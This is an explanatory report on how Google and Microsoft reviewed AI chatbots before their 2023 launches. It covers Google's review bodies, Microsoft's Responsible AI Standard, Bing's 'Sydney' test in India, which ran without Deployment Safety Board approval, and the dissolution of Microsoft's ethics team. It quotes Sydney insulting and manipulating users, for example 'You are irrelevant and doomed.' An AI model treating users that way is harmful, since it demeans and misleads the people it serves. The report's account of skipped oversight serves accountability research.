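# Responsible-AI reviews during the 2023 launches of Google Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat

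## How Google and Microsoft reviewed AI products before ChatGPT

Bard and Bing Chat are chatbots that Google and Microsoft released in early 2023, a few months after the start-up OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft, which had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, built its chatbot into the Bing search engine and unveiled it in February. Google opened Bard to its first users about six weeks later. Both companies employed people to examine AI products for harm before release. According to staff accounts, leaked recordings and later sworn testimony, managers bypassed, overruled or laid off those people. Both companies dispute parts of this.

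To judge whether competition weakened the reviews, readers need to know how strong they were before, especially whether a reviewer's objection alone had ever stopped a product.

### What a chatbot is and why it states falsehoods

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text from news articles, social media and other internet sources, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. To answer a question, the model calculates which word or part of a word is likely to follow, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A chatbot is a large language model with a conversational interface, usually after further training on how to answer people.

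Nothing in that procedure checks whether the answer is true. The model produces text that resembles its training data, and a false sentence can resemble that data as well as a true one. The name and address of an invented restaurant, for example, can look just like those of a real one. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. People who had used tools built on LaMDA, Google's conversational model, told the Wall Street Journal that the tools made things up, including restaurants. The article is available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. In it, Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared the models to a child who feels obliged to answer and makes up something plausible. Since the invented answers are as fluent as the correct ones, a user cannot tell them apart by tone. The same mechanism can also reproduce the abuse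 and prejudice in the training text.

Developers can reduce hallucination by filtering a model's output, training it to admit ignorance, or "grounding" it, which means giving it search results to base its answer on. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Alice Chambers of *Technology Record* that grounding was the company's main defence against hallucination in Bing. The previews that Google and Microsoft gave in February 2023 still contained factual errors.

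Chatbots are hard to review because users can ask them about anything from scuba diving to self-harm, whereas a tool that sorts photographs can make only a limited range of mistakes. Reviewers can only sample a chatbot's behaviour, so much of the work is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its faults before users do.

### Launch reviews and launch gates

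A launch review examines a product's possible harms before release. If the product must go through the review before release, the review is a launch gate. The gate is binding if a negative finding stops the launch, and advisory if managers may proceed anyway. Companies also run voluntary reviews, which a team in a hurry can skip.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's product reviews are binding or only advisory. If reviewers think a product is unsafe and executives also want to wait, perhaps because they fear embarrassment, the company holds the product back in either case. The difference shows only when executives want to launch and reviewers still object. Google's executives were in no hurry to release a chatbot for most of the years before ChatGPT, so the company's caution in that period is limited evidence that its reviews were binding.

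### Google

Google's review system grew out of a 2018 employee protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. Google dropped the project, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven AI Principles. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reprints them. They commit the company to AI that is socially beneficial, avoids unfair bias, is tested for safety and is accountable to people, and they also cover privacy, scientific standards and permitted uses. A separate list names applications that Google will not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The list also covers technology likely to cause overall harm, but it allows Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm only if the company believes that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Almost any product carries some risk,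 so the effect of this rule depends heavily on who judges the risks and benefits.

The Responsible Innovation group handled reviews first. Jen Gennai, who co-wrote Google's AI principles, founded the group in 2018, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. By 2022, Google counted more than 200 employees across the company in full-time responsible-AI roles. The central Responsible Innovation group carried out hundreds of reviews that year, according to Google's progress report. A panel of senior experts ranked above the group, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. Google described this three-level structure six months after publishing the principles, when it had already completed more than 100 reviews. The executive council was later called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC).

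A review started when a team submitted its project. The reviewers identified which principles the project touched, estimated the scale and likelihood of good and bad outcomes, consulted privacy or security specialists, and looked for precedents among earlier decisions. In 2022 the group adopted a more formal method, which defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers began with the "inherent" risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. Even before ChatGPT gave the company a commercial reason to avoid delay, they also had to consider the harm of not launching, such as a diagnostic tool never reaching patients.

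Google's accounts differ somewhat on how binding a review's findings were. According to an undated Google summary of the process, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, and the executive council decides when several products might be affected. *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a 2022 Google post, lists three possible results: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. According to that year's progress report, reviewers provided "launch guidance", which ranged from approval to "more holistic rework". The first two accounts suggest that findings were binding, while the third suggests they were closer to advice. However, the post states that the ATRC made the final decision on new applications that might affect several product areas. A chatbot that might be added to search, the Assistant and office software is an obvious candidate for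 an ATRC decision, in which case the Responsible Innovation group could recommend a halt but not impose one.

There was a wider gap in how products entered review. In the 2022 post, Google wrote that a team "can request" a review before launch. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, cites two employees who said that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. The article describes three exceptions: research papers needed review, Google Cloud reviewed its customer deals and its products for release, and Gennai's group carried out a mandatory "sensitive topics" review of AI research in delicate areas such as biometrics, identity features or children. None of these explicitly covers a general chatbot for adults. Google also scored products for readiness in several categories,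 and in some, such as child safety, engineers had to reach 100 per cent. That threshold comes closest to the definition of a binding gate.

The Wired article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* credits Google's Responsible Innovation group with sometimes blocking ideas and with stopping the release of AI image generators. Google's own account of one generator, Imagen, partly supports this. Google barred the model from depicting people, even in internal tests, because it feared deepfakes and demeaning stereotypes. Employees who tried it were disappointed, especially because rival models had no such limit, and the researchers then relaxed the rule to exclude only photorealistic faces. Google still did not release Imagen to the public, citing the biases that remained. Comparison with competitors was therefore already weakening the safeguards in 2022, but only slightly.

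Chatbots followed a similar course over a longer time. The engineer Daniel De Freitas had built one called Meena, which Google revealed in a 2020 research paper, and his team wanted to release it at least in a limited form. Google's leadership refused, saying it did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article carried by Communications Today, cites three people with knowledge of the process who also said Google had judged Meena too risky to release. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years and that the company had held it back for various reasons.

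The team, which by then included the researcher Noam Shazeer, gave the project more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Pichai showed recorded conversations with it at the company's 2021 conference. De Freitas and Shazeer asked for a public demonstration but did not get one, and they left late that year to found their own chatbot company. In 2022 Google let invited outsiders try LaMDA through an online space called AI Test Kitchen and a writing workshop for authors. LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by that year's progress report.

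In early November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, explained the policy to the Associated Press. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as ruling out a release that let people produce material in bulk without controls, saying "not at this stage". He did not think it would be responsible for Google to be the company driving that.

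It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the reviewers. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that executives also feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2022. A chatbot that makes up answers is a danger to a business that depends on finding correct ones. Google was able to hold back a chatbot for years, but caution and commercial interest mostly favored the same decision, so it is unclear whether the Responsible Innovation group could have done this against the executives' wishes.

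Google's treatment of two other critics suggests that dissent could put an employee's job at risk. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, a research group separate from the Responsible Innovation group. In 2020 Google blocked them from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their tendency to produce abusive or discriminatory language. Research papers were among the few things Google reviewed without exception, and in this case the review was binding. Gebru left in December 2020. She said that Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it to colleagues; Google said that it had not fired her, and that the research was not rigorous enough. Mitchell left in February 2021, after Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct by copying work emails to a personal account.

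To repair the damage, Google put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak. Grant and Bass (2021) described the reorganisation as an attempt to stabilise the teams in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. In May 2021, Google promised to double its AI ethics staff. It also revised its review of research papers and assigned personnel specialists to sensitive departures, according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). But Samy Bengio, a manager the Ethical AI team had come to see as an ally, had resigned in April 2021, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. A year after the promise to double the staff, Tech Brew (2022) reported that Google had given few details about it, although Croak said the teams were still growing.

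More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the two departures were a turning point. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, called it "a scary time" and said the company hires ethics staff to say that a product is not ready, but they slow everyone else down when they do. This makes it easier to see why a launch reviewer might hesitate to write a negative finding, though it doesn't show that anyone punished a reviewer for writing one.

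### Microsoft

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing unit released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Users goaded it into making racist remarks and expressing support for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down within a day. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch. In the closing passage of his post, which MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* reproduces, Lee argued that AI improves through use by many people, often in public, and that the company should enter each such trial "with great caution".

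In February 2023, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said Tay had taught the company to get serious about safety and ethics rather than never to try again (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). He added that because of this preparation, OpenAI's new model met less internal resistance than one might expect. Some Google employees also cited Tay as a reason for caution over Meena. Microsoft came to see its review system as what made a public launch possible, an attitude different from Google's and perhaps less protective.

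The Office of Responsible AI, under Crampton, was the centre of the system. It set company-wide rules, mainly through the Responsible AI Standard. The first version took effect inside the company in 2019, and Microsoft (2022) published the second in June 2022. The Standard requires a product team to complete an Impact Assessment early on, describing who will use the system, for what, and whom it might harm. The team needs approval from designated reviewers before development starts, and must update the assessment and repeat the review at least once a year and before each new stage of release. It must also write a plan for withdrawing the system if it fails after launch, and estimate how long that would take.

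The Standard requires approval before development can begin, but its rules for release are less strict. Teams set "Responsible Release Criteria", measurable standards that the product ought to meet, and test against them. A product that misses its criteria can still be released if the team documents what it will do next. If a system misses its criteria on human oversight, for example, the team consults the reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If it fails on reliability, the team reassesses the system's intended uses and updates the documentation.

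Product teams had to report sensitive uses, meaning those that could do significant harm to people or society, to the Office of Responsible AI for closer review. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives the example of facial recognition for traffic stops and prisons. An employee submitted the proposal through a central tool, and an adviser gathered the facts with the Office and looked for earlier guidance. A case without a precedent could go to a Sensitive Uses Working Group. The Standard probably came closest to a veto in letting the Office "decide how to proceed" when a system could not meet extra quality requirements imposed because of a sensitive use.

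Such reviews did limit some products. In a post accompanying the Standard, Microsoft (2022) reported that it had restricted access to a service that imitates human voices and was retiring facial-analysis features said to infer emotion. Both were tools for business customers, and neither was a flagship product competing with a rival's.

In undated training material, Microsoft names the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters. The Aether Committee, a body of internal experts, advises that team and the Office. Each engineering group also has Responsible AI Champs, employees who take on the role alongside their normal jobs and are meant to inform decision-makers "instead of policing". The material may describe a somewhat later arrangement than the one in place in 2022, but it is consistent with the Standard about who had authority.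 The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was also supposed to review powerful OpenAI models before release.

The Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the rules to the products they were working on. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member said that people would read the Office's principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job was to show them. The team created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft broke it up between October 2022 and March 2023. The team trained and advised product leaders, and its influence depended on joining projects early and on managers taking its advice. Neither Platformer nor the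 New York Times mentions any power to hold back a release.

Five current and former employees told the New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow the Office's guidelines. Crampton replied that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". On paper, Google and Microsoft had similar review processes. Reviewers could ask for changes and sometimes refuse approval, and senior executives made the final decision on the largest and newest products.

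### Timeline, May 2022 to July 2023

Most of these dates come from Communications Today, Insurance Journal, Platformer and Fortune (2023). The first date is approximate because the New York Times placed the Microsoft warnings ten months before March 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Microsoft employees warn in writing about the technology behind a planned chatbot |
| June 2022 | Microsoft publishes the second version of its Responsible AI Standard |
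| October 2022 | Microsoft cuts the Ethics and Society team to about seven people |
| Early November 2022 | Zoubin Ghahramani explains why Google is holding back its generative AI |
| Late 2022 | Microsoft tests Bing's chatbot in India |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's leadership declares a "code red" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
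| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft unveils the new Bing with its chatbot |
| February 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of Bing chats |
| 6 March 2023 | Microsoft tells the remaining Ethics and Society staff that it is eliminating their team |
| March 2023 | Two Google reviewers submit their risk evaluation of Bard |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to some users |
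| July 2023 | Google opens Bard in the European Union |

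## The 2022 test of Bing's chatbot in India and the joint safety board

In 2022 Microsoft gave some Bing users in India answers from an unreleased OpenAI model before the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had examined the test. Microsoft denied this in June 2024 and then confirmed it. People still disagree about how much of the test ran on the new model, who at OpenAI knew, and what the DSB did once it found out.

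### How the board was meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a paper for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means building the model into a product, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's models in Bing. Staff prepared a file for the DSB on how they had looked for, measured and tried to reduce risks, with results from adversarial testing and sometimes from outside evaluators. The review included "capability discovery", an attempt to find out what the model could do. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product to check that its safeguards worked.

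The same model can end up in a search engine, a programming tool and an office assistant, so it makes sense to first review what it can do, before any of them ship. The product review can then focus on how the model behaves in one setting with the filters on. A product team that skips the first review has to guess which abilities and faults its safeguards should cover.

Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had established the DSB's processes in 2021, well before any regulation required them, and had applied them to several models, including GPT-4. The board was supposed to review models before release, and Microsoft's description includes no exemption for small trials. However, the description does not state the board's thresholds, name its members or explain whether a negative finding would stop a release.

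### What users in India met

Microsoft was testing a chatbot in Bing long before it received GPT-4. In February 2023 Caitlin Roulston, its director of communications, told The Verge that "Sydney" was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models". According to her statement in Business Today's *Microsoft's Bing AI chatbot 'Sydney' was secretly tested in India for years* (2023), Microsoft began testing it in India in late 2020. The Verge reported that public tests began in 2021 in a small number of countries, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023).

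Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice president in charge of search and AI, said in the company's *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. He called the model game-changing and much more powerful than GPT-3.5. Microsoft later named GPT-4 as one of the models behind Bing Chat. If his date is right, nobody in India could have received answers from GPT-4 before then.

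On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving" on Microsoft Answers, the company's support forum. According to The Decoder, Gupta had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was superior to it, and its replies turned rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from the thread, "I do not need or want your feedback."

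Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) notes that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it. But people lose their temper with software, and a search engine that responds with personal insults is faulty regardless of who started the argument.

Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, but a forgery seems unlikely. A hoaxer would have had to guess the chatbot's codename, which the post gave correctly apart from one letter, and its manner, about three months before users in the United States began publishing very similar conversations. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, suspected a hoax until he traced the thread to Microsoft's website. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy survives.

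Marcus found another complaint besides Gupta's, dated 5 December 2022, which showed the chatbot mixing manipulative replies with emoticons. A user quoted by Semafor wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative answering on the forum did not seem to recognise the product and asked whether the post was about "a Bing issue".

The earliest firm date for the misbehaviour is the complaint of 23 November, one week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Futurism was wrong to place the Indian test shortly after that release. The forum post shows that the Sydney trial was running by then, but not which model wrote the insults. Microsoft has accepted that the part of the trial that used GPT-4 took place before the DSB's review, but has not publicly dated it more precisely. Gupta's conversation resembles those of February 2023, when Bing ran on GPT-4,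 so GPT-4 was probably already answering some questions in November.

If so, Microsoft bypassed the DSB before ChatGPT was released to the public, so alarm over ChatGPT cannot explain the decision. An older commercial motive could still explain it. Microsoft had a powerful new model and a search engine far behind Google's, and Ribas wrote that seeing the model inspired his team to work on putting it into Bing.

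### How the missed review became public

When bloggers and reporters found the forum posts in February 2023, they asked why Microsoft had launched a chatbot with a known fault. The claim that a review was missing came out only in June 2024, when Kevin Roose of the New York Times interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. Kokotajlo helped organise a group of current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness and secrecy.

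He cited the Indian test as an example of safety procedures that rarely slowed anything down. He said some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing being tested contained GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. He said the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

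Much of this was second-hand, and Kokotajlo had strong views about his former employer. He had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, which put at risk shares he valued at about $1.7 million. That makes it harder to suspect him of bad faith, but he could still have been misinformed.

Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The NZ Herald's copy of the article includes this denial but not the later correction.

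After the Times published the story, Shaw reversed himself. He said Microsoft had looked again and found "a small flight" of Bing that had "mixed in" answers from an early form of GPT-4. Microsoft calls a trial that gives a feature to a limited group of users a flight. Shaw also said that the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although the tests received approval later.

The correction deserves more weight than the denial because it went against Microsoft's interest and followed a second search. It also confirmed Kokotajlo's claims about the model and the missing approval, the two he was least able to verify himself. The first answer is troubling even if Shaw gave it in good faith, because Microsoft's own rules required teams to document their AI systems, yet less than two years after the test the company could not correctly tell a newspaper which model its search engine had used.

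His reference to a "predecessor" is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's October 2023 paper, which dates the DSB's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them. Perhaps the companies had a review process first and turned it into a formal board later, in which case the requirement may have been less settled in 2022 than the paper suggests. But in his second statement, Shaw treated approval as something the tests needed and eventually got.

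In March 2025, attention shifted from Microsoft to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when The Wall Street Journal published part of a book by its reporter Keach Hagey about Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company and could dismiss Altman, was separate from the DSB, which reviewed models. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, Altman failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. Business Today (2025) reported that the independent directors learned of the test informally. It described the test as GPT-4's first deployment outside OpenAI's controlled environment.

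Hagey's account describes two other disputes over DSB approval. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also reportedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need to go through the DSB. The company's head lawyer denied saying this, according to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #12*. Zvi, a severe critic of Altman, nevertheless thought that skipping the DSB for this model was "not crazy". If the allegations are accurate, the India test was one of several occasions when OpenAI's leaders were unsure or misinformed about what the DSB had approved.

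The New Yorker added the recollections of two insiders in April 2026, in an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. According to the article, an employee took Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the episode was "just kind of completely ignored". Hilton belonged to the same group of critics as Kokotajlo, so they are not entirely independent witnesses. The employee's word "breach" is more telling, because it suggests that some staff already regarded the review as compulsory before the matter became a public controversy.

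A month later the test came up in federal court in Oakland, California, where Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over its transformation from a non-profit research organisation into a huge business. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) McCauley testified more broadly that the directors were supposed to oversee the business but could not trust that the information they received let them make informed decisions.

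Campbell had taken a position in the case before she testified, as one of 12 former employees who asked the court in April 2025 to accept their brief (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. TechCrunch reported no challenge to her description of the Indian test.

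The jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so it did not rule on what happened in India, and no court finding supports the sworn testimony.

### What remains in dispute

Everyone who has spoken about the test since Shaw's correction accepts that an early version of GPT-4 answered some questions from Bing users in India, and that the DSB had not reviewed the test beforehand. Shaw did not say how many users were involved, and his phrase "mixed in" implies that other answers came from older models. Reports that Microsoft "released GPT-4 in India" therefore make the test sound larger than anything Microsoft has confirmed. The New Yorker's description of the model as "an early version of ChatGPT" is also confusing, since ChatGPT was a separate product that ran on GPT-3.5 when it launched.

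It is also uncertain who knew. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. His account seems at odds with Roulston's statement that insights from India had helped inform the new Bing. Both could be true if the team studied usage figures and ratings but overlooked the support forum.

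At least some OpenAI employees knew about the test, since one of them told McCauley. It is harder to establish what Altman knew and when. In his 2025 post, Zvi wrote that Altman had "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. In 2026, he wrote that someone at Microsoft had run it without approval and that Altman had neglected to tell the directors. The second version is closer to the other accounts, which support a charge that Altman did not tell the directors about the test afterwards but do not show that he agreed to it in advance.

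Kokotajlo said the DSB did nothing to stop the wider release, and Shaw said the tests received approval later. These statements are compatible, since Kokotajlo may have regarded a late approval as inaction. Settling the matter would require knowing whether the DSB saw the users' complaints before it approved anything, and whether it attached conditions. The timing is hard to establish from Kokotajlo's account, because the "series of reports" about strange behaviour could mean the Indian complaints of late 2022 or the far more numerous complaints after the public launch in February 2023.

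The Bing team released the chatbot to users in India before the DSB had made a finding or been asked for one. This is a different kind of failure from managers overruling a reviewer, and it gives little evidence of whether the DSB would have held firm if it had objected.

### What a review on time could have caught

Campbell told the court that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The concern is that a team allowed to skip a review whenever it believes the risk is low is doing the reviewer's job, and nobody will notice the difference until the team misjudges a more dangerous model. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, made much the same point, saying that what mattered was "the process issue".

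Campbell was asking for a rule that people follow reliably, and such a rule could still be lenient. Her argument therefore survives the objection that a small trial is a sensible way to learn about a new model, and that requiring a full review before every experiment would discourage companies from running them. The objection has some merit, but the DSB's thresholds already offered a way to exempt weak models, and GPT-4 was the most capable model OpenAI had. If the companies also wanted to exempt small trials, they could have written that into the rules.

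Zvi thinks the stakes were higher than she allowed. He argues that text about Sydney entered the data used to train later models, so the test may have permanently affected AI systems. This is speculative, and the Indian test is probably not the main cause, because a few forum posts from India attracted almost no attention at the time, while the conversations of February 2023 made front-page news.

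Microsoft's executives have given reasons to doubt that the DSB would have discovered the insults if it had reviewed the model in time. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said of the chatbot's later outbursts that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Ribas wrote that his team had learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months of laboratory work, including that very long conversations could confuse the model and change its tone. The hostile behaviour also reached the public even though, according to Microsoft, it and OpenAI had red-teamed the model extensively before the February preview and other testers had looked for problems in ordinary use.

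The testers may have been looking for other things. A reader of Marcus's newsletter quoted a longer version of Parakhin's message, in which he called the problem "a genuine surprise" and said the team had focused on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security. A chatbot can pass tests for false statements, slurs and hacking and still become spiteful after an hour of argument, which a tester would discover only by arguing with it for that long. This would have taken little effort to try, but a reviewer in the autumn of 2022 would have needed to think of it. The people who tested the product more thoroughly a few months later apparently did not think of it, or did not do it enough.

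A review could more plausibly have improved the trial itself. The DSB could have asked how Microsoft would collect complaints, who would read them, and what behaviour would end the test. It could also have asked for a limit on conversation length, which Microsoft introduced within days once the problem became embarrassing. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard already required a fresh review before each new stage of release. Shaw's statements concerned only the DSB, so it is unclear whether the Bing team considered the new model a new stage.

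Scott's argument that only real users can reveal some faults supports taking the Indian trial seriously. At least one real user there found the fault and described it in detail on Microsoft's own website eleven weeks before the public launch. The representative who answered complaints on the forum did not seem to know what the product was. If the DSB had required a working way for users to reach engineers as a condition of approval, Gupta's complaint might have reached someone who could act on it.

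The DSB later approved Bing. If it did so after November 2022, its late review had better evidence available than a review done on time, because users had by then described the behaviour in writing. In that case, either nobody showed the DSB those complaints, or it saw them and did not think they were serious enough to delay Bing.

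## Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and the pressure to ship

Around the time of the Indian test, Microsoft broke up Ethics and Society, the team that raised ethical problems while designers were still working on a product. The team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven in October 2022, and Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023. In a leaked recording, the executive in charge blamed pressure from above to ship OpenAI's models quickly. Microsoft replied that it had moved most of the staff elsewhere and that its responsible-AI work was growing, which its figures partly support.

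### What the team added to the rules

The Ethics and Society team turned the Office of Responsible AI's rules into design choices. Microsoft's transparency principle, for example, does not specify whether a chatbot should call itself "I" or use emojis. Bing's chatbot did both, and the team worried that people would mistake it for a human.

A former member told Platformer that the team also created rules where none existed. It published a "responsible innovation toolkit" that included its role-playing game. Its last large task was to look for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's technology into all its products. Members said they generally tried to support product development, but that Microsoft's leaders became less interested in the team's long-term thinking as the company focused on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals.

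### The warnings of 2022

In about May 2022, ethicists and other Microsoft employees wrote several documents about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They warned that it could fill Facebook groups with false stories, make people worse at thinking critically and erode the shared facts that society relies on, according to the New York Times article in Communications Today. If the date is right, they wrote this before GPT-4 reached Microsoft that summer, so they were worried about fluent chatbots in general. Because harms like these build up over years and mostly outside the product, testers can't check for them as they check for slurs, and a manager with a deadline can easily put off dealing with them.

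Crampton told Chambers that when the new model arrived, Microsoft immediately assembled testers to probe the raw model for its capabilities and limitations. Such testing helps a company decide which safeguards a chatbot needs, but the employees' documents were also relevant to whether it should build one at all.

Ethics experts working on the chatbot wanted to know what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Three people involved in the work told the Times that they never got an answer. Without knowing the training data, reviewers can't check it for private information or prejudiced sources, and can only try prompts that might expose a problem. Crampton replied that experts across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that "key people" had access to the training data. Both accounts could be true if those key people did not include the ethics experts who asked.

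Some employees also argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that got details wrong, according to one person with direct knowledge of the discussions. Crampton answered that linking the chatbot to Bing's search results had made it more accurate.

The team's most concrete warning was a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn a written description into an image. Platformer reported that in tests, prompts with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team predicted complaints from artists and damage to Microsoft's brand. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of their DALL-E images, because it doubted that typing a prompt gave someone a claim to a near-copy of another person's work.

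The memo proposed that Microsoft block prompts containing the names of living artists and create a marketplace where searching an artist's name would bring up work for sale. Employees said that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of test countries in October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible-AI team. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made other, perhaps smaller, changes, so the memo seems to have had some influence.

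The team presented the problem largely as a risk to Microsoft's brand. It depended on persuading managers, so it had good reason to appeal to what they already cared about. Its legal worries were reasonable too. In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, for allegedly using more than 12 million Getty images without permission. The lawsuit did not involve Microsoft, but the memo had raised a similar point about artists who never agreed to let anyone train a model on their work.

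### Montgomery's explanation

John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, met the team after the October reorganisation, and Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models and the ones after them "into customers hands at a very high speed". He said much of the team would move to other parts of the company because of that pressure.

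One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that Microsoft's negative effects on society were significant and had always concerned the team. Montgomery refused because "the pressures remain the same", and told the employee, "You don't have the view that I have." He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving from the central group to the product teams.

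Platformer gives no exact date for the meeting, but it says the team's end on 6 March 2023 came about five months after the reorganisation. Montgomery therefore probably spoke in October 2022 or soon after, before ChatGPT came out.

If so, the success of ChatGPT cannot explain the first and larger cut. Microsoft's leaders were already in a hurry. Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI, according to the Times. Scott had been worried about rivals since at least 2019, when he sent Nadella and the co-founder Bill Gates a four-page email about OpenAI saying that competitors' progress in AI had him "very, very worried", as Confino (2024) reported. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

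Montgomery's account may be slightly self-serving, since a manager delivering bad news has some reason to blame his superiors. But it fits what the Times reported about Nadella, and Montgomery could have given the team a more flattering explanation, such as the one Microsoft later gave the press.

### The last five months

Most members moved to other groups, and those who stayed said they were now too few to carry out their plans. They joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it rushed to launch the chatbot. In December, Montgomery told them by email that their work was still vital and that more teams "will also need our help", according to Communications Today. After the launch, they documented their remaining concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its mistakes, or think it was human.

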